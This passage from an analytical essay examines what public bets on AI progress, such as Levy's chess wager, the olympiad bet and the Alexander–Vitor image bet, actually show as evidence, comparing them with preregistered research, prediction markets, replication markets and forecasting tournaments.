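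Both percentages rest on few independent periods. There are about a hundred ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, but they overlap, so a single boom in metal prices appears in ten of them, and only about ten are separate. Sixty-one per cent of ten is about six, and a fair coin could easily land heads six times in ten. The later analyses show that Simon could easily have lost in 1990, but neither they nor his one win shows whether he was right about scarcity.

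In an older example from AI, David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet in 1968 that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, took the other side, others joined him, and the stakes reached £1,250. In 1978 Levy played the strongest program of the day, Chess 4.7, and won by 3.5 games to 1.5. In 1989 a program called Deep Thought beat him by 4 games to 0.

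Levy won his bet fairly, and the people who thought a machine could beat him were also right. Suppose that in 1968 an optimist gave a machine a 50 per cent chance of winning by 1978 and a 95 per cent chance by 1990, while a sceptic gave 10 per cent and 50 per cent. Levy's win in 1978 was 1.8 times as probable on the sceptic's forecast (90 / 50), so someone who judged by that result alone would have moved towards the sceptic. After it, the optimist would give a machine a 90 per cent chance of winning by 1990 (45 / 50), and the sceptic would give 44 per cent (40 / 90). Deep Thought's win therefore favours the optimist by a factor of about 2. Together the two results favour the optimist by only 45 to 40, so the bystander should trust each forecaster almost as much as she did in 1968.

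Recording only who won a bet also discards information about how close the result was. Chess 4.7 beat Levy in one game and drew another, and Levy said afterwards that it was much stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. A sceptic who wins narrowly against an opponent that improves every year has good reason to become less sceptical. The olympiad was close in the opposite direction, since one point less in 2025 would have meant no gold, and Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit.

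### Which bets people make and hear about

A tally of settled bets would be a poor guide even if every bet were independent and well dated, because people don't choose their bets at random. Christiano blamed part of his bad estimate in the olympiad wager on adverse selection, meaning that Yudkowsky had picked, out of everything they had discussed, the claim he most disagreed with. An opponent who can choose which of a person's hundred forecasts to challenge will tend to choose one of the worst.

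Yudkowsky's account makes the selection look less one-sided. In a comment on Christiano's post, he stressed that he had first named several things that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, or a doubling of the world economy within four years before the world ends. None of these became a bet. Christiano had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found none that would be settled in time. So in the only recorded bet, Yudkowsky backed the surprising outcome.

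An open offer selects in a similar way. Anyone could accept Barnett and Besiroglu's bet on their seven milestones, and the terms were most attractive to people who saw that the milestones were easier than the two men supposed. A badly drafted offer is therefore more likely to be accepted than a well-drafted one, and the person who made it is more likely to lose.

People rarely count refused bets when they judge a forecaster's record. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including rising temperatures and rising carbon dioxide levels. Simon declined because the trends did not measure human welfare directly. His objection was fair, since he had never claimed that carbon dioxide would fall. But his record remained one famous win, and it would probably have looked different if he had accepted.

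Publicity also selects among bets after they are settled. If twenty independent wagers had the olympiad's probabilities, and 8 per cent were the correct figure, the chance of at least one long shot coming in would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81 per cent. If exactly one did, the full set of results would favour the person who said 8 per cent by nearly three to one. But the success would make the news because most people had thought it impossible, while the nineteen failures would go unreported. A reader who heard only about the success would shift their odds by a factor of two in the wrong direction.

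Deadlines also distort the count. If people bet on whether AI will reach some milestone within ten years, the optimist can win at any time, but the sceptic can win only at the end. Suppose people make a hundred such bets today, and AI reaches half the milestones at an even pace over the decade. After five years the score will be 25 to 0 for the optimists, although the final score will be 50 to 50.

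In the 2020s, those who expected fast progress won the image bet, the olympiad wager and both of Barnett's bets. But Barnett conceded years before his deadlines, so his losses are counted early, while many of the bets that sceptics could still win have not come due. The image bet and the olympiad wager ran to their last scheduled test, so early settlement cannot explain their results. They are real evidence for fast progress, though both came due within two months of each other in the same boom.

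Bets on the end of the world have the opposite flaw. If Caplan loses his bets with Yudkowsky and Colburn, nobody will be left to record it, so people will only ever see bets in which the world survived, however great the danger was.

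## Is a bet closer to exploratory research or to a confirmatory test?

Vitor compared his bet to the playful, exploratory phase of research. Exploratory research produces hypotheses, and confirmatory research tests them on new data. Scientists have argued about this distinction since at least the 1950s.

In 1956 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot insisted on separating exploratory from confirmatory research. He allowed researchers to run statistical tests while exploring, as long as they realised that the results were not evidence. Suppose a psychologist compares chess players with other people on 20 unrelated traits, and calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. Even if the two groups do not differ, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If she names one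 trait beforehand and tests only that, the probability is 5 per cent.

According to Busato (2024), De Groot thought exploration was virtually useless unless precise hypotheses and tests followed, and he complained that researchers used the word as a euphemism for badly conducted tests. The American statistician John Tukey valued exploration more. He wrote in 1980 that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer, and that teachers neglect exploration partly because confirmatory methods are easier to teach.

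After many well-known findings in psychology failed to hold up, reformers returned to de Groot's rule. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, distinguish prediction from postdiction, the use of existing observations to form a hypothesis. Hindsight makes it easy to mistake one for the other. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* adds that researchers can make this mistake without noticing, when they fit a theory to a result and then remember having held the theory all along. Nosek and his co-authors recommend preregistration, in which researchers define their questions and analysis plan before they see the outcome.

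*Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2022) quotes Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin, who define confirmatory tests as planned tests of hypotheses formed beforehand, and exploratory tests as unplanned tests of hypotheses formed afterwards. A bet looks confirmatory by this standard. Alexander and Vitor wrote down their prediction, threshold and date three years before the final test, in a public comment thread that recorded the time. A study registry keeps a similar record for scientists.

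In *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman rejects the distinction, arguing that a graph and a significance test are both ways of checking a model against data. If he is right, whether we call a bet exploratory or confirmatory matters less than which idea it checks and how well.

### What a test needs first

A scientist can preregister a hypothesis and still not be ready to test it. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) describes how psychologists filling in preregistration forms had to justify their sample sizes by the size of the effect they expected. Many had no idea what to expect, so they entered a conventional "medium" effect or whatever their software suggested.

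Scheel and her co-authors blame the missing groundwork. A theory leads to an observable prediction only through a series of further assumptions, which they call the derivation chain. Researchers need clear concepts, measures that capture them, an account of how the concepts affect each other, and limits on where the theory applies. They also need to check practical assumptions, such as whether participants understand the task. If any of these is weak, the prediction may fail even though the theory is right.

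Vitor's chain of reasoning started from the theory that a program without an internal model of the world cannot grasp the meaning of a complicated sentence. It ended with the prediction that the best image model of June 2025 would fail at least three of five prompts. Almost every step in between was poorly defined. Compositionality is about relations between objects, but the prompts also specified styles, and Alexander rejected one raven picture in 2024 because it was not stained glass. Nobody knew how often two people would agree on whether a picture matched its prompt. It was unclear from the theory whether a program without a world model would fail every time or only most of the time, which could decide the bet because the model got ten tries at each prompt. It was also unclear how simple a scene would have to be for such a program to get it right.

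The least secure assumption was that the winning program would have no internal model of the world, and the bet's terms did not require anyone to check this. After ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes, Vitor could have given up his theory or kept it and inferred that 4o had acquired a world model, since the result fits both conclusions.

### How the image bet compares

| | Confirmatory study | Exploratory study | The image bet |
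|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | before the data | during or after | before the data |
| Measure | reliable in earlier studies | still in development | five prompts from a comment thread |
| Sample | large enough for a precise answer | often small | five prompts, ten images each |
| Changes to the procedure | rare, with reasons | part of the work | only if both bettors agree |
| Question | stays the same | can change | stays the same |
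| Outcome | evidence for or against a hypothesis | a better question | a winner |

The bet commits people to as much as a confirmatory study does, but its tools are closer in quality to those of an exploratory one. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and his co-authors, separates registering a prediction, which shows where the hypothesis came from, from registering a plan of analysis, which shows how the researcher will produce the evidence. Alexander and Vitor registered their prediction completely. Their plan of analysis covered the number of images and the pass mark, but it left out who would grade the pictures if Gwern did not and what to do about an ambiguous prompt.

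Professional researchers leave similar gaps. Even preregistered studies rarely remove all flexibility from the analysis or give unambiguous criteria for success, according to Scheel and colleagues. Nosek, one of the main advocates of preregistration, later admitted that making decisions before an analysis takes practice, so two people drafting their first bet in a comment section are unlikely to do better than researchers.

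The pilot study is the closest match to the image bet among the kinds of groundwork that Scheel and her co-authors list. A pilot is a small trial of the procedure that mainly produces a list of things that went wrong. In rural Bangladesh, one team piloted a standard experiment on generosity, in which people decide how much to give up for others who are socially closer or more distant. The participants were confused because the experimenters had assumed that everyone reads a scale as running from less on the left to more on the right.

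The image bet turned up faults of this kind. For example, the top hat was ambiguous, the raters disagreed about the bell, and ten tries was too generous. Anyone designing a better test of image generators could learn from these faults, whoever won the $100, so his analogy describes well what the bet taught people.

### A bettor cannot change the question

Exploration works largely because a researcher can drop a question that turns out to be bad. In the early eighteenth century, experiments on electricity produced seemingly contradictory effects. Charles Dufay tried one material after another, recorded which could be electrified, and varied the distance between objects. He then proposed that there were two types of electricity, and that bodies with the same type repel each other while bodies with different types attract. If he had begun by betting a colleague that electrified bodies attract,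 some pairs would have attracted and others repelled, and the two men would have spent their time arguing about which pairs counted. Dufay discovered that the question had to be split in two, but a bet would have held him to the original version.

Vitor was in this position soon after he signed. A researcher who noticed that ten tries made the test too easy would have changed the rule and started again, but Vitor honourably spent three years keeping to a rule he no longer believed in.

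Alexander's approach was closer to exploratory research. He tried several models, replaced the people with robots and looked for the best result. In *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, Waldron and Allen (2022) argue that trying many methods is vital for discovery but also produces false positives, so a stricter test has to follow. Alexander's mistake was to announce a winner before anyone had run that test.

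A single bet therefore cannot both hold people to their word and let them improve the question, but a series of bets could. Once Vitor saw the problem with the ten tries, he could have offered Alexander a second bet on the same prompts, with only one image per prompt, and left the first in force. Comparing the results would have shown how much the extra tries mattered.

There is also reason to be suspicious when a bettor calls a bet "exploratory". Vitor first made the comparison after Alexander had claimed victory, when it made an apparent defeat look less important. De Groot objected to that sort of timing. Vitor did not use the comparison to get out of the bet, though, and he conceded when he lost. Still, someone who intends a bet as exploration should say so in the terms, before either side has anything to explain away.

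### Pinker's defence of changing the test

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Marcus and Davis were right not to commit themselves to a fixed test. In a letter first published on the blog Shtetl-Optimized, he addresses the charge that critics of GPT-3 were moving the goalposts. He sees their lists of its mistakes as scientific probes of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, rather than as "benchmarks or long bets that they have to rest their case on". Scientists devise more sensitive tests as they learn more about a phenomenon, so he thinks it makes no sense to settle on one benchmark permanently.

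Besides the mistakes, he points to how much training GPT-3 needed. It took half a trillion words, which he equates with about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become quite good at language in three years. Children also need people and things around them to learn from, while GPT-3 learned from text alone. Hearing children of deaf parents, for example, do not pick up spoken language from radio and television.

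Pinker is right that we can learn little from Alexander's bets about how the human mind works, because a model could perform as well as a person without working like one. Pinker doubted that every new model would avoid the blunders of the last, but added that even if it did, this would not show that people produce language as GPT-3 does. So better pictures or fewer blunders are about as probable on his view as on the opposite view, and neither side has a reason to bet on them.

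Pinker separates this from the engineering question of whether bigger models of the same kind will become more humanlike. For that question, the freedom to keep changing the test is a drawback. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them, and he attributed this to the program's inability to represent what a person intends. People now use its successors for all three. He could correctly answer that companies gave the later models a good deal of extra training, but he had not said which achievement would count against his explanation.

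A scientific probe can include such a statement without anyone betting money. Pinker's argument about children suggests a bet. Half a trillion words in 10,000 years is 50 million a year, so on his figures a three-year-old has heard at most 150 million. Two people could bet on whether a model trained on 150 million words will match three-year-olds on an agreed language test by a certain date. This would test his hypothesis much more directly than further puzzles about grape juice would. If the test proved poor, they could design another and bet again.

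### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson wants betting to be part of how science works. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990; revised in *Social Epistemology*, 1995), he complains that academics earn rewards for being popular and telling a good story, and too few for being right. He proposes markets in which anyone could bet on disputed scientific questions. Newspapers would report the going odds as current expert opinion, and scientists who made strong claims would have to back them with at least a token sum.

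He traces the idea to a challenge from about 1651. Established doctors were keeping physicians who used chemical remedies out of the medical schools. These physicians offered to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and pleurisy from hospitals and army camps. The two sides would divide the patients by lot, treat half each and count the funerals, with each side staking 300 florins. The wager shows that a bet can be as rigorous as the test the bettors choose. It was a confirmatory test even by modern standards, since it assigned treatments by chance and counted deaths, which are hard to misjudge. If 30 per cent of 500 patients died, the difference in death rates between the two halves would have had a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

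Another of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Geologists took it seriously only in the 1960s, after his death. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered odds implying a 20 per cent chance that he would be vindicated. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave those odds unchallenged. Hanson also imagines a foundation that puts money into a market on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement, buys bets while others are still misinformed, publishes its result, and makes $400,000 when the price moves. The laboratory's bets pay for its research, but the question is still settled by measurement.

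Hanson describes a bet between two people as "a very thin market". Alexander and Vitor agreed to even stakes in June 2022, and the stakes stayed even while the models improved enormously. In a market, the price would have changed with each new model, people who knew more about image generation could have joined in, and Vitor could have sold his side when he noticed the flaw in the terms. Hanson's judges can also divide a verdict, for instance by giving 98 per cent to one side. Under that rule, the rater who could not decide about the llama's bell could have divided the verdict instead of pretending to be sure.

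His scheme only works for questions that people eventually agree on. He concedes that the morality of abortion or the nature of God may not qualify, and that some old scientific controversies may have used concepts that no longer make sense. He suggests that historians take a random sample of old disputes and see how many were ever settled. People may abandon the dispute over whether a program "really understands" language without settling it, in which case a market could not pay out.

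### Betting on whether studies will replicate

Psychologists and economists have tried a limited version of Hanson's idea. *Gambling can save science* (2015) quotes the journalist Ed Yong's account of how it began in a bar. The economist Anna Dreber was telling her husband and their roommate Thomas Pfeiffer about a psychological finding that she thought was cute but unlikely to be true. She wondered how good her instincts were, and Pfeiffer mentioned Hanson's paper.

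Dreber, Pfeiffer and others later ran markets alongside large projects in which scientists repeated published experiments, usually with more participants. Traders were given tokens to buy and sell contracts. A contract paid one token if the original finding replicated and nothing otherwise, and the organisers exchanged the tokens for money at the end. Before trading, the participants had also given their own probabilities in a survey. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four of these projects. In the table, a market is right if its final price was at least 50 per cent for a finding that replicated, or below 50 per cent for one that did not.

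| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The traders clearly knew something, since predicting failure every time would have been right only about half the time. But they were too optimistic. The average price implied that 63 per cent of the findings would replicate, and 49 per cent did. In the economics project, the market did no better than predicting that every study would replicate. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) notes that a forecaster who always predicted failure in social psychology would be right 75 per cent of the time, because only 25 per cent of studies in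 that field had replicated.

Trading added less than Hanson might have hoped. The market forecasts were 73 per cent accurate, and asking the same people for their opinions gave 66 per cent, a difference of about seven findings out of 103.

A newer project gave weaker results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave each trader $50 worth of points to bet on whether classic experiments about social behaviour and decision-making would replicate. Market prices implied that 70 per cent would, and 57 per cent did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, compared with 0.58 in the four older projects, but with only 28 studies the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. They advise caution because they had not preregistered their own analysis. They conclude that scientists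 learn far more from running a replication than from predicting one.

In all five projects, the bet and the test were separate. Other scientists had already chosen the sample size, written the procedure and defined success as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original result. The traders only had to forecast the result. Alexander and Vitor had no such study to bet on, so their five prompts also had to serve as the test.

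### A test with 200 prompts

In criticising the image bet, Marcus pointed out that most drugs in Phase 1 trials never make it through Phase 3. *Lessons from the first two years of operating a study registry* classes Phases 1 and 2 as exploratory and Phase 3 as confirmatory. If the image bet was like an early trial, a larger, confirmatory bet could follow it.

The two sides first agree on a type of scene, for instance three objects with two unusual relations between them. A third person writes 220 prompts within those limits and keeps them secret. Raters grade pictures for 20 of the prompts as a pilot, and the bettors use any disagreements to tighten the rules. They then discard those 20 because, as *Preregistration of exploratory research* puts it, the same data cannot be used "to generate and test a hypothesis". The model draws one image for each of the other 200 prompts. Five raters, who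 do not know who made the image or which side it helps, describe each image before reading its prompt and voting.

The 95 per cent margin of error for a success rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 200 prompts and a success rate of 50 per cent, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. If the model gets 100 scenes right, its true rate for scenes of this kind is probably between 43 and 57 per cent. With five prompts, the margin is 44 points, so a score near the middle would be consistent with almost any true rate. Halving the margin from 7 points to 3.5 would take 800 prompts.

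The bettors also fix the pass mark before anyone sees a picture. Suppose Vitor claims that the model draws at most half of such scenes correctly, and Alexander claims that it draws at least 70 per cent correctly. They could set the mark at 120 out of 200. A model with a true rate of 50 per cent would reach it about three times in 1,000, and a model with a true rate of 70 per cent would miss it about once in 1,000. If the true rate is 60 per cent, both claims are wrong and the model would reach the mark about half the time.

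The margin accounts only for chance in which prompts the writer chose. If she built all 200 from 20 templates, and the model tends to pass or fail a whole template at once, the test is little more informative than one with 20 independent prompts, and the margin grows to about 22 points. The margin also leaves out rater error. If raters pass one in ten of the wrong pictures and reject one in twenty of the right ones, a model that is right half the time will score 52.5 per cent on average, however many prompts there are.

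The test would cost more than the $200 that Alexander and Vitor had at stake between them. Five raters who spend a minute on each of 200 pictures need almost 17 hours in total, which comes to about $330 at $20 an hour. Hanson's solution to this problem is an audit lottery. In his example, a market holds $10, judging costs $5, and the judge may take no more than 10 per cent of the money. The traders therefore gamble the $10 for a one in five chance of $50. If they win, they can pay the judge within the limit. If they lose, there is no money left to award, so they don't need a verdict. With the same limit, Alexander and Vitor would gamble their $200 for a 6 per cent chance of about $3,300, and neither would risk more than his $100. They would probably find this frustrating, since 94 times in 100 they would never learn who was right, but a hundred pairs of bettors who did this would pay for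 about six careful tests.

### Tournaments

Bettors can also turn to a forecasting tournament, a contest in which many people give probabilities for many questions and receive scores. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, and squares it. Low scores are better. A person who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely and says so can expect a penalty of

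0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If she exaggerates and says 90 per cent, her expected penalty rises to 0.25. Her expected penalty is lowest when she gives the probability she believes, so the organisers learn it exactly, whereas an even bet shows only that her probability is at least 50 per cent.

A tournament also shows whether a forecaster's success lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* gives the results of a yearly contest, not specifically about AI, with 2,975 entrants. Peter Wildeford won, and the best computer program came ninth. Wildeford regularly finishes in about the top 20. Someone guessing at random would have roughly a 0.7 per cent chance of finishing that high in a field of this size, so luck cannot plausibly explain a string of such results.

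The Forecasting Research Institute began its large tournament on existential risk in the summer of 2022, just as Alexander and Vitor were making their bet. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) includes "They were all wrong" in its headline, which is roughly fair because language models did much better on the tournament's benchmark questions than most of its experts and superforecasters had expected. In 2026 the institute still thought that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

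These results show that whole groups of forecasters made the same error, which a bet between two people cannot show. If Vitor had lost to Alexander in 2023, the bet alone would not have shown whether he was unusually pessimistic or whether most informed people would have lost too.

A bet has other advantages over a forecasting tournament. Tournament organisers choose questions that suit hundreds of people, while two bettors can look for the exact point on which they disagree. Each bettor also has an opponent with a reason to search the wording for loopholes. And a bet ties the forecast to a public argument. Readers cannot tell from the probabilities why the superforecasters expected slow progress, but they can find Vitor's reasons in the comment thread.

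A bet can also supply a tournament with questions. After Alexander and Vitor agreed on terms, the organisers of a forecasting contest at Astral Codex Ten asked entrants whether any model would satisfy them by the end of 2023, and Metaculus posted a similar question. Many people outside the bet therefore gave probabilities on five prompts from a comment section, with no say in the wording or the choice of grader. When Chen ruled that DALL-E 3 had fallen one picture short, they could complain but not change the ruling.
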